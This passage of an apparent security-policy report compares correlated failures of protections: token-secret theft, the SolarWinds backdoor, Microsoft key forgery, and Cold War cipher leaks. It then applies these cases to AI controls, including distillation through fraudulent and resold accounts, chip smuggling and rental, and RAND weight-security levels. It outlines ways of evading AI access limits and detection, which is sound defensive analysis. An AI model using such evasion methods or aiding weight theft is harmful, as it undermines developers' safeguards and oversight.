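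Coviello had a commercial reason to prefer a low count, while Alexander spoke later and had access to intelligence. But Alexander was also describing his own command's success. Cyber Command had replaced every RSA token in the Defense Department and seen no related intrusions there, which he attributed partly to its actions. Nobody outside the attackers' organisation knows how many attempts they made.

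### The SolarWinds update

The Texas company SolarWinds makes Orion, software that monitors computer networks. Orion has to see most of a network, so administrators commonly give it very broad privileges. Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, broke into SolarWinds in 2019. Congress's audit office, the GAO, reports in *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response* (2021) that the intruders first inserted test code into Orion as a dry run. In February 2020 they began hiding a back door in a file that SolarWinds then sent to customers in ordinary updates.

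Careful customers check an update's digital signature to confirm who published it. These updates passed that check because SolarWinds, unaware that the file had been altered, had signed it with its genuine certificate. The customers' network monitoring did not help either, because the attackers got in through the monitoring software itself.

At some of the organisations they chose to pursue, the intruders then attacked the sign-in system. Many organisations have a central identity service that checks an employee's password and any second factor, then issues a signed token. Email, file storage, travel booking and timecard systems accept the token without repeating the checks. CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies, Critical Infrastructure, and Private Sector*, an alert from the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, describes how the intruders obtained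 the signing certificate and made their own tokens, which the agency calls "unauthorized but valid". Services would accept these tokens however strong the organisation's passwords were.

Intruders bypassed multi-factor login in another way in an attack that the security firm Volexity attributed to the same group. They stole a secret key belonging to the victim's multi-factor system and used it to generate a cookie that got them past the second check.

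The response also depended on the compromised systems. The intruders targeted the mailboxes of IT and incident response staff, so defenders who discussed their plans by email risked revealing them to the intruders. CISA told defenders to use other channels. It also warned that fixing individual accounts and servers would probably not remove an intruder who could forge tokens, and that an organisation in this position should treat its whole identity system as compromised.

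FireEye, a cybersecurity company, detected an intrusion into its own network in November 2020 and later told SolarWinds that Orion was compromised. By then the intrusions had been under way for at least eight months. Microsoft told several federal agencies that someone had breached their unclassified systems, and a group of companies jointly redirected the back door's traffic to an address Microsoft controlled. This cut off back doors that were still waiting for instructions, but not intruders who had already set up another way in.

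SolarWinds first reported that up to 18,000 customers could have been vulnerable and later estimated that the intruders had hacked fewer than 100 of them through the update. House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Chairwoman Maloney Issues Statement on GAO Audit of Federal Agency Response* (2022) reports that nine federal agencies were among the victims. The intruders wanted intelligence and deliberately pursued only a few valuable targets, and some of the 18,000 had downloaded the update in circumstances where the back door could not have worked. The difference between 18,000 and 100 therefore doesn't show that the customers' other defences stopped the intruders.

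Better protection of software updates would not have kept the SVR out everywhere. CISA investigated incidents that seemed to be the work of the same group at organisations that did not use Orion, or where the intruders had not exploited it. In some of these incidents, they had guessed passwords or used badly secured administrator accounts. A fault tree would put these routes under an OR gate, since any one of them could let the intruders in, and several led to the same identity system.

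### The Microsoft signing key

Microsoft runs separate identity systems for consumer accounts, such as Hotmail, and for company and government accounts. Each has its own signing keys, so a thief with a consumer key should not be able to open a government mailbox. In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to China, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, used a consumer key to open mailboxes at 22 organisations. The Cyber Safety Review Board also counted 503 breached personal accounts connected with those organisations. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

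The separation between the two systems had broken down some time earlier. Customers had asked for a single place where their software could look up Microsoft's active signing keys, and Microsoft provided one that listed both systems' keys. But Microsoft did not adequately update the programming tools developers used to check tokens, so some applications, including email, accepted tokens signed with either kind of key, and nobody at Microsoft had noticed.

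The key should also have been out of service. Microsoft had created it in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. The company replaced enterprise keys automatically but consumer keys still by hand, and it stopped replacing consumer keys in 2021 after the manual process contributed to a major outage. It had no automatic alert to notify the responsible teams of the age of active keys.

The thief needed the key to leak, stay active and work on the wrong system. The last two conditions had ordinary causes, an outage and a customer request, which were unrelated to each other or to the thief. They are what James Reason called latent failures. They made no difference until somebody stole a key, and then they gave the holder access to practically any mailbox on Microsoft's email service.

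How the group got the key is still unexplained. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, including a dishonest insider and a quantum computer able to break its encryption, but had confirmed none of them when the board finished its review. In September 2023, the company had said publicly that the group probably took the key from a file saved during a system crash. It soon found it had no evidence for this, but didn't correct the statement until March 2024.

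The State Department caught the intrusion. Its security analysts had written an alert, known internally as "Big Yellow Taxi", that used a log of each time a program opened an email and looked for programs that didn't normally do so. The alert had produced false alarms before, and the activity in June could have been innocent, but the analysts investigated and contacted Microsoft on 16 June. Microsoft at first suspected stolen passwords or infected devices, and took ten days to discover that someone was forging its tokens.

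CISA later reproduced the group's method of extracting the emails and concluded that the group could not have avoided leaving entries in that log. A forged token misidentifies the person reading the mail, but the reading still leaves a record. An analyst who knows the normal access patterns can therefore notice unusual activity even when every identity check has passed.

This detection still depended on Microsoft, which generated the log and supplied it only to customers with a more expensive licence. Few if any of the other victims had that licence. The Commerce Department learned of its breach from Microsoft on 23 June but could not examine what had happened earlier, because Microsoft had not collected the detailed records for customers without the licence. The British victims had the same problem.

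State could see the intrusion but could not stop it, because only Microsoft could revoke the key. According to Microsoft's first account, Storm-0558 was taking data from Commerce on 21 June, five days after State raised the alarm. The shared identity system had let the group use one key to reach 22 organisations, but it also let Microsoft shut the group out of all of them at once by blocking that key. The group almost immediately switched to phishing, sending deceptive messages to try to get back into the same mailboxes.

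Google's investigators connected at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 with the group behind the RSA theft. If they are right, the same adversary used the same method in both cases, stealing the secret that generates credentials rather than the credentials themselves.

### Navy ciphers, John Walker and the USS Pueblo

During the Cold War, the US Navy enciphered its radio messages on machines whose settings changed every day according to printed key lists. It guarded both the machines and the lists. The designers assumed that an enemy would eventually capture a machine, so the messages were supposed to stay secret as long as the keys did.

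On 23 January 1968, North Korea seized the USS Pueblo, an American intelligence ship, and held its surviving crew for eleven months. The sailors tried to destroy the secret equipment and papers on board but ran out of time, so North Korea obtained several types of cipher machine and their manuals. The United States replaced the keys the ship had carried and kept using the same types of machine with some modifications, which was enough by the designers' reasoning.

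It was not enough, because the keys had also been leaking for several weeks. In late 1967, John Walker, a Navy communications specialist at the Atlantic submarine headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, had gone to the Soviet embassy in Washington and offered to sell the keys. He kept selling them until he retired from the Navy in 1976, and by then he had recruited a friend, Jerry Whitworth, who had similar access. The usual repair for a captured machine is to issue new keys, but the Soviets were getting those too.

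The two losses had no component in common. North Korea's navy captured the machines at sea, and Walker, an American in financial trouble, copied the keys. Some writers have suspected that Moscow asked North Korea to seize a ship to get machines it could use with Walker's keys, but historians who have worked in Eastern European archives think North Korea acted on its own. The losses combined because both secrets reached the Soviet Union, which could keep one until it had the other.

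It is uncertain how much the Pueblo added, because Walker also sold technical manuals from which Soviet engineers might have been able to rebuild the machines. Estimates of the damage rely partly on Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB officer who defected briefly in 1985 and told American officials that the Soviets had deciphered more than a million messages. He was repeating what colleagues had told him, and no one outside Russia has been able to check the figure.

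The operation lasted more than seventeen years, and the Navy's security measures never exposed Walker. His former wife, who had known about the spying for years, reported him to the FBI in November 1984, and agents arrested him the following May. He pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted Whitworth in 1986.

### A. Q. Khan and the centrifuge designs

Gas centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it, and the enriched uranium can fuel a power station or, at higher enrichment, a bomb. In the 1970s, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands developed them through a joint company, Urenco. Three kinds of protection were meant to keep this technology out of new nuclear weapons programmes: the partners vetted their staff, they classified the designs, and governments controlled exports of nuclear equipment.

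Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco in 1972. He was cleared only for limited work, but in autumn 1974 he spent about two weeks at the enrichment plant in Almelo helping to translate secret German documents on a new centrifuge. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 and soon took charge of its enrichment project. A Dutch government inquiry later concluded that Pakistan had probably obtained essential centrifuge technology through him.

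The vetting and the classification failed together because the classification depended on the vetting. Anyone the company let into the building could see much more than his clearance covered. The theft also weakened the export controls, which different officials ran. Khan knew which European firms supplied Urenco and what each part was for. The control lists of the time covered complete centrifuges far better than their components, so his buyers bought components, including thousands of hard steel tubes from a Dutch firm.

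Even so, of the three protections, only export controls still had some effect after the theft. Pakistan needed inverters, devices that regulate the electricity supply to the centrifuge motors, and bought a first batch in Britain in 1978. After a member of Parliament asked questions about the sale, the British government restricted further exports. Khan's network then tried to buy inverter parts in North America. Canadian police made arrests in 1980, but earlier shipments had already got through.

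Pakistan first enriched a little uranium in 1978 and could probably have built a bomb by the middle or late 1980s. It is hard to say how much of that decade was due to export controls, since the early centrifuges also kept breaking down for technical reasons. Khan claimed that the embargoes taught Pakistan to make the parts itself, which may be true, but learning to make them took time.

Chip controls would probably delay someone who stole an AI model less than export controls delayed Pakistan. Pakistan had to build a plant with thousands of centrifuges before it could use the stolen centrifuge designs, whereas a stolen model may need only one server.

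Several people had noticed Khan in time. A colleague, Frits Veerman, reported his suspicions to his superiors, who did not act on them. In October 1975, after further warning signs, the firm moved Khan to less sensitive work. Nobody arrested him, and he left the country two months later. In 1983, a Dutch court convicted him in his absence of trying to obtain secret information, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because he had never properly received the summons.

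### What fell and what held

| Case | Protections that looked separate | What connected them | What still worked | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA and Lockheed | Tokens and PINs at thousands of customers | RSA's records of the token secrets | Lockheed's watch on its own network; new tokens | RSA, then Lockheed |
| SolarWinds | Signed updates, network monitoring, sign-in checks | Trust in one supplier and one signing certificate | FireEye's watch on its own network | FireEye |
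| Microsoft key | Separate consumer and enterprise sign-in, key expiry | One signing key that both systems accepted | State's log alert; revoking the key | The State Department |
| Walker and the Pueblo | Cipher machines and daily keys | The state that obtained both | Very little | Walker's former wife |
| Khan | Staff vetting, secret designs, export controls | One employee's knowledge | Export controls, in part | A colleague and his employer |

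In the three computer cases, prevention failed at several points at once, and someone else's monitoring uncovered the intrusion. RSA also noticed the theft from its own network in progress, but too late to keep the data. Coviello contrasted this with a 2011 study by the telecoms company Verizon, in which 86 percent of victims learned of their breach from others, such as the police or a customer.

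Detection held in only some of the five cases. Lockheed found its intruder within weeks, after some data had begun to leave. State took about a month, and FireEye's discovery came after eight months or more. Walker's former wife reported him after seventeen years, but she was a witness who changed her mind, and no security plan could have relied on that. Khan was detected, but the response failed.

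In the computer cases, separation mattered most in the kind of evidence used. Lockheed and State caught intruders who had working credentials by looking at what they did after logging in. CISA gives the example of a personnel department account that opens a database of cyber threats. The account's token may be genuine, or as good as genuine, but nobody in personnel needs that database. An outside company that only rechecked the same credentials would have missed all of this. State, however, caught its intruder with a log from the same provider whose identity system had failed.

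*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) includes the argument that defenders have an advantage because attackers must penetrate all defences, and the argument that attackers have an advantage because they need only one success. The breaches are compatible with both arguments. The attackers had to get past every protection, but one success, such as stealing a signing key, defeated several at once. Detection after entry gave the defenders another chance that did not depend on the key.

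The value of detection also depends on whether the defender can undo the loss. RSA could replace the tokens and Microsoft could revoke the key, which made the stolen secrets useless. The Navy could issue new keys but could not take back messages that the Soviets had already recorded. The Dutch government could not take back the designs, and a developer that discovered the theft of its model's weights would be in the same position unless it interrupted the copying. For the compute threshold and the access limit, discovering the theft a day later is nearly as bad as never discovering it. The identity check is different because a thief who rents chips has to keep renting them, so a warning could still help the cloud provider find him.

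### Breaches that nobody reports

These breaches don't show how often protections fail together, because the public record greatly overrepresents joint failures. When a second layer stops an attack, the organisation usually has nothing it must report and often doesn't know that the first layer failed, whereas a failure of both layers may lead to hearings and an official inquiry.

The size of the distortion is easy to calculate for two layers. Suppose an attacker has got past the first. Let q be the chance that the second also fails, a the share of those joint failures that become public, and b the share of successful stops that do. Then, among the public cases:

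apparent failure rate = q × a / (q × a + (1 − q) × b)

If half of the joint failures become public but only 1% of the stops do, a second layer that fails 10% of the time will appear to fail about 85% of the time. A reader of the news would conclude that second layers are nearly useless, even though this one stops nine attackers in ten. The apparent rate is correct only if the two publication rates, a and b, are equal, and nobody knows either of them. The same problem affects what AI developers disclose about attacks on their own services.

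These cases offer a few signs of successful defenses that are missing from the record. The Defense Department's replacement tokens may have defeated several attacks that left no trace. SC Magazine reports that 19 federal agencies did not classify SolarWinds as a "major incident". Two of them had determined that no systems or data were compromised, and 16 gave no further explanation. An analyst could not tell from this how often a second layer had worked. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022) adds that agencies had kept their data to varying standards, which limited the evidence investigators could collect.

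SolarWinds is unusual because the number of exposed customers is known. Fewer than 100 of the 18,000 recipients became victims, about half of one percent, but the rest include both customers whose defences worked and customers the SVR never tried to enter. To estimate how often the other defences failed, an analyst would need to know how many customers the SVR tried to enter.

Selection also makes detection look more successful than it is. Breaches detected within minutes seldom become famous, and those never detected cannot, so the known cases are mostly ones in which prevention failed and somebody noticed later. The pattern in the table would therefore appear even if most intruders were never caught.

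Undetected cases distort the failure rate in the opposite direction. If only one joint failure in a thousand came to light and the other figures stayed the same, the apparent rate would be about 1% instead of the true 10%. State espionage may be closer to this end of the range, since a state that has copied a secret has good reason to keep quiet. A reviewer of the Navy's cipher security in the summer of 1984 would have found that the Navy had lost the Pueblo's machines and changed the keys, and would have seen no sign of further harm.

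## What has happened to AI controls in use

The public record of attempts to get around AI controls covers about two years. Most of it comes from American developers and the US government, which both have reasons to stress the threat from Chinese competitors. It contains a lot about access limits and a fair amount about export controls on chips, which serve some of the same purpose as a cloud identity check. No regulator appears to have publicly accused a developer of understating its training compute to stay below a threshold. This may be because no developer has done it or because nobody could detect it.

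### Distillation campaigns

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using a total of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models and train their own models on them. In a June letter to two US senators, which Euronext reported, the company accused Alibaba of a larger campaign.

| Firm accused | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts | Period |
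|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | No separate figure | Before 23 February 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds | Before 23 February 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No separate figure | Before 23 February 2026 |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | 22 April to 5 June 2026 |

Alibaba's alleged total works out at about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer might easily reach, so a cap on each customer's use would have done little to stop it. Anthropic says it recognised the February campaigns by patterns across accounts, such as near-identical requests, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and Anthropic traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it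 was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

As at Lockheed and the State Department, the access checks failed and someone later noticed unusual activity inside the system. Anthropic could close the accounts but not recover the answers already given.

In February Anthropic also said it had strengthened verification for education, security research and startup accounts, the kinds that fraudsters exploited most. The Alibaba campaign began two months later and collected more than the other three combined. Either the stronger checks did not work very well, or Anthropic had become better at spotting what got past them.

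Other accusations were similar. OpenAI told American lawmakers in February that Chinese companies were trying to "free-ride" on its work, according to The Express Tribune (2026). The White House made the same charge in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September the NSA, America's signals intelligence agency, issued a joint advisory with CISA and the FBI. It named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.

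SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies say these firms have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies' advisory also accuses Moonshot of distilling 18 American models. The agencies call distillation the core of the firms' strategy and think the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it. SecureWorld notes that they offer no direct evidence of state direction.

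SecureWorld reports that the advisory ties DeepSeek's campaign to the training of its V3 and R1 models, and lists Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4 among the targets. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before any of those three targets existed. DeepSeek could have used their answers to train later versions, but not the original models.

The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that none of the six firms responded to requests for comment and that a Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the advisory as an attack on China's AI development. China's commerce ministry had already answered the accusations against Moonshot in July. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, translated the ministry's response as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. According to the accompanying summary, the ministry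 denies that Chinese companies distilled American models and also argues that distillation is common in both countries.

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a firm gained. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a university team that selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's models. Alibaba's accounts would have collected 5,000 answers in about eleven minutes at the rate Anthropic alleges. If a few thousand well-chosen answers can teach a model a particular skill, a developer could block 99% of a campaign and still fail to stop a rival from copying that skill.

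According to the Reuters article, distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people who know the Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Nobody has published an experiment that would settle this, such as training the same model with and without the American models' answers.

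### Resold and borrowed access

Anthropic says the distillers bought access from proxy services, which open accounts in bulk and resell access to them. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* cites research from May 2026 by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who found these "transfer stations" operating openly on the shopping site Taobao, on GitHub and on Telegram. The American agencies say the services charge a fraction of the official price.

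The earlier calculation assumed that 5% of attackers were strong against every control and the rest were weak. In a market like this, an attacker who could never get past a developer's checks can pay a reseller who already has, so weak attackers become more like strong ones against the access limit.

The resellers are also the closest recorded case of an access limit and a cloud identity check failing together. Anthropic says the networks spread their requests across its own service and the cloud companies that also sell Claude. The operators had therefore got past the customer checks of at least two businesses. Anthropic does not say whether they used the same false documents or payment cards at each. These customers were buying answers instead of renting chips, and the draft federal rule might have required stronger proof of identity than the cloud companies did. Still, an organisation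 that can maintain thousands of false customers at one company has most of what it needs to do the same at another.

Other routes rely on real people. According to SecureWorld's report on the advisory, StepFun pooled its employees' accounts and spread its requests among them. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group in an online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. The group got in partly through the access of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems. This is a mild case of the insider in the earlier table. The access limit failed, but the group did not get the weights, and Anthropic could still cut off their access to the model.

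Ordinary criminals also use resold access. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with either cheap open models or illicitly resold access to closed ones. In a fault tree these two routes would sit under an OR gate, so shutting down the resellers would still leave criminals with the open models. Those may be good enough, since the agency found the attacks faster and cheaper than before but not novel.

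### Chips bought, smuggled and rented

Smuggling chips takes different skills from opening false accounts. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global had pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025 they had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, using paperwork that misdescribed the goods and hid their destination. At roughly $30,000 each, that is about five thousand chips, half as many as in the earlier example of a month-long training run. The case shows that one small firm could handle large volumes, but not how much smuggling the authorities missed.

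A Chinese company could often avoid smuggling chips by renting them abroad. The licence requirement for sales to Chinese-owned companies in other countries dates from November 2023, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. It did not cover rentals, so a Chinese company could lawfully use servers abroad that it might not be allowed to buy.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) refers to a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. Whether that broke any rule depends on who owned the chips and what the exporter knew, and an intermediary makes both harder to establish.

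The November 2026 rule was meant to close this gap. It added new licence requirements and restored earlier ones for several groups of countries, according to Morrison Foerster. China can still lawfully obtain some chips. Under the January rule in the Federal Register, exporters can ship China and Macau up to half as many of an approved chip as they ship to US customers.

There are early signs that the November rule matters commercially. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres have begun to sound out American clients to replace Chinese demand. It also cites an index showing that the price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in November, though the drop could have other causes. Data centres that already serve Chinese firms have a 90-day grace period that runs until about 17 February 2027, so the rule has barely begun to take effect,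 and nobody yet knows how well officials will enforce it.

### Moonshot under both controls

Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, is the clearest case of a firm that the US government accuses of evading both kinds of control. Anthropic had already named it in February. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports the accusations that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, made six days later. He said Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", probably for training, and had distilled Anthropic's Fable model through an internal platform that switched between access methods to avoid detection. The GB300 belongs to a line of Nvidia chips that the United States bars from sale to Chinese firms.

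The first accusation refers to both acquiring and accessing the servers. The supplier needed a licence if Moonshot acquired them, but if Moonshot only accessed them remotely, it may have been using the arrangement that stayed lawful until November. Kratsios described both as breaches and published no documents with his post. Nvidia and Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment.

Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that researchers quickly objected to the distillation claim, citing a lack of evidence, and that some credited K3's technical innovations. Moonshot could hardly have built K3 on Fable's answers from the start, because Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, only 37 days before K3 came out, and eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* dates a restriction on the model to 12 June. Moonshot could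 have used the answers in the last stages of training, where developers teach a nearly finished model particular skills with far fewer examples. This fits SecureWorld's account of the September advisory, which mentions supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, both of which usually come late in training. The advisory repeats the claim about Fable with more detail about methods, but it comes from the same government that made the original claim.

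Alibaba and Z.AI, like Moonshot, appear under both headings. Alibaba faces the distillation charges and the report about Johor. Z.AI is in the September advisory, and the new chip rule threatens its next model. That makes at least three of the six firms, but the overlap is weak evidence that the controls fail together. Any company that trains a large model needs both data and chips, and investigators look hardest at companies with good models. A firm that had failed to get round either control would have no impressive model, so it would not attract this attention.

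Delays are more informative, because a firm with one capability that defeated both controls would lose little when either became stricter. But people familiar with the matter, quoted in The Business Times, describe delays from both controls. They say Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November. One source attributes the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation and says the chip rule could now push the release into 2027.

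Each workaround seems to have been useful separately, and neither replaced the other, because false accounts supply Claude's answers and a server in Thailand supplies computing power. The law also treats them separately, since American export controls do not cover distillation, as Osmonbekov (2026) notes in Fortune.

This evidence is thin. The sources are anonymous, and Moonshot's figure is a forecast for a complete loss of access, which is more than the rule requires. A company might exaggerate the harm to soften the rule, or play it down to reassure investors. Z.AI also had another way to keep going, at least for a while. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion weights. It says GLM-5.4 matches models three or four times that size.

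The controls are not wholly independent either. Reuters describes distillation, which saves computation, as a way for China to offset the chip curbs. Anthropic instead stresses that a distiller needs advanced chips to make use of millions of answers, so restricting chips also restricts distillation. A simple calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose the time between releases depends only on computation, so that it equals the computation a new model needs divided by the computation the firm can do each month. Distillation reduces the computation needed, and overseas chips increase the computation the firm can do each month.

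| What Moonshot still has | Months between major releases |
|---|---|
| Distillation and overseas chips | 6 |
| Overseas chips only | 9 |
| Distillation only | 12 |
| Neither | 18 |

The 6- and 12-month figures come from the Business Times report. The other two assume, for illustration, that distillation saves a third of the computation. On these assumptions, each control multiplies the delay by the same factor whether or not the other works, so repairing one is worthwhile even if the other is failing. Each control also adds more months when the other works. For example, stopping distillation adds three months if Moonshot has its overseas chips and six if it does not.

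The two workarounds have one firm in common, Moonshot. It has the money and engineers to attempt both, and its home government has not stopped it. In terms of Eckhardt and Lee's model, Moonshot is a strong attacker against each control, even though it needs different tools for each. The compute threshold played no visible part. The American threshold lapsed in January 2025, and nothing in the accusations suggests that Moonshot had to evade any other.

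### How far open models trail

An access limit protects a new capability only until open-weight models can match it, so the protection lasts roughly as long as open models lag behind closed ones. Most of the best open-weight models are now Chinese.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Moonshot's Kimi K3 made the gap look smaller still. Moonshot claimed that K3 performs "competitively" with Fable 5, which had been out for five weeks (Gordon, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*). But MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports that Moonshot also admitted to "a noticeable gap in user experience" compared with Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. Some critics suspected Moonshot and other Chinese developers of training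 their models to do well on benchmarks.

Five weeks is also too short a figure for judging an access limit. Anthropic had given selected organisations Mythos Preview, a model of the same class as Fable 5, in April. K3 came about three months after that and still fell somewhat short, so the restriction gained at least that much time. The lag behind models that developers keep to themselves must be longer, but outsiders cannot measure it.

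The gap may now widen. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says Chinese models could lag by up to nine months because of the chip controls and the crackdown on distillation. Moonshot's own forecast also implies a longer lag. Between releases, a developer's best model stays the same while its rivals improve, so its average lag is the lag on release day plus half the interval to the next release. Lengthening that interval from six months to twelve adds three months to the average, even if each new model is as close to the frontier at release as before.

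That is probably an upper estimate, because developers publish smaller updates in between and another firm may fill the gap. Moonshot itself released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, less than four months after K3, and it was the leading open-weight model in early December, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

The lag links the controls to one another. When chip controls slow the developers of open models, every developer's access limits protect its models for longer. When a distiller publishes the weights of its student model, people who could not have opened a false account themselves can use the abilities it copied, which partly removes the original developer's access limit for everyone. Anthropic adds that the student is unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards.

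## How well AI companies protect weights, staff access and encryption

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can bypass both the compute threshold and the access limit. How often those two controls fail together therefore depends largely on how hard the weights are to steal.

### RAND's five security levels

The most widely used scale for how well AI developers protect their weights comes from RAND (2024), an American policy research institute. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and national security officials. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover, and estimated which attackers could manage each. It then defined five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker that a developer's protection should withstand.

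| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers attacking at random | Multi-factor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, hardware security keys for staff |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them; two independent layers of security |
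| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing; four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use; eight independent layers |

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach. It thought standard products and practices could not protect any internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt at detailed requirements for data centres.

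Much of the benefit of the higher levels depends on the layers being independent. Suppose each layer fails 10% of the time. If the layers fail independently, two fail together 1% of the time and eight fail together one time in a hundred million. If a tenth of each layer's failures come from a cause that defeats every layer, the beta-factor model puts the chance of all the layers failing together at 1.8% for two layers and 1.0% for eight, so the six extra layers remove less than half the risk.

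RAND also warns that strength against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weakness against another.

The levels are expert judgments, and the experts agreed less about states than about criminals. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The estimates of what each attacker can do date from 2024. If AI tools now let a small criminal group do what only a larger one could do then, a developer's protection can become inadequate even if the developer changes nothing.

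### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below Rand's security level 3 (SL-3), according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied their security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Mehta writes in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that the same security reviews placed both companies below level 3.

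Anthropic objected that RAND had done the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. This is a reasonable objection to a precise rating, because an outsider can't easily tell whether a company has two independent layers of security or one layer and a plan for another, and could rate it too high or too low. Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report.

Anthropic's own statements, however, support the claim that it is below level 4. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of the company's report, Anthropic designed its current protections to withstand criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It treated sophisticated insiders and state attackers with novel chains of "zero-days" as out of scope, and added that no frontier developer meets the higher bar of protecting against them. Zero-days are software flaws that the vendor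 doesn't yet know about, and RAND expects level 4 attackers to have large numbers of them.

The dispute is therefore mainly about whether Anthropic fully meets level 3, which concerns criminals and insiders. Anthropic's own standard once excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). On 14 May 2025 the company widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under that standard.

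Critics have also questioned whether Anthropic meets the standard as written. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an online forum post, points out that the standard covers corporate espionage teams, which would include any at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic runs its models on some of these firms' machines, so their staff may be much closer to the weights than an ordinary spy would.

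The public evidence on OpenAI's rating is thinner and consists mainly of the Financial Times' sources. Outsiders have broken into both OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reports that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, got into OpenAI in September 2026. In October, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #192* that friendly hackers had reached Anthropic's Slack, its internal messaging service, through flaws at a third party. These break-ins do not establish a RAND rating, because someone who can read a company's messages would still have more to do to copy its weights. But both companies rely heavily on Slack, so a single flaw there could expose them both at once.

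### How likely a theft is

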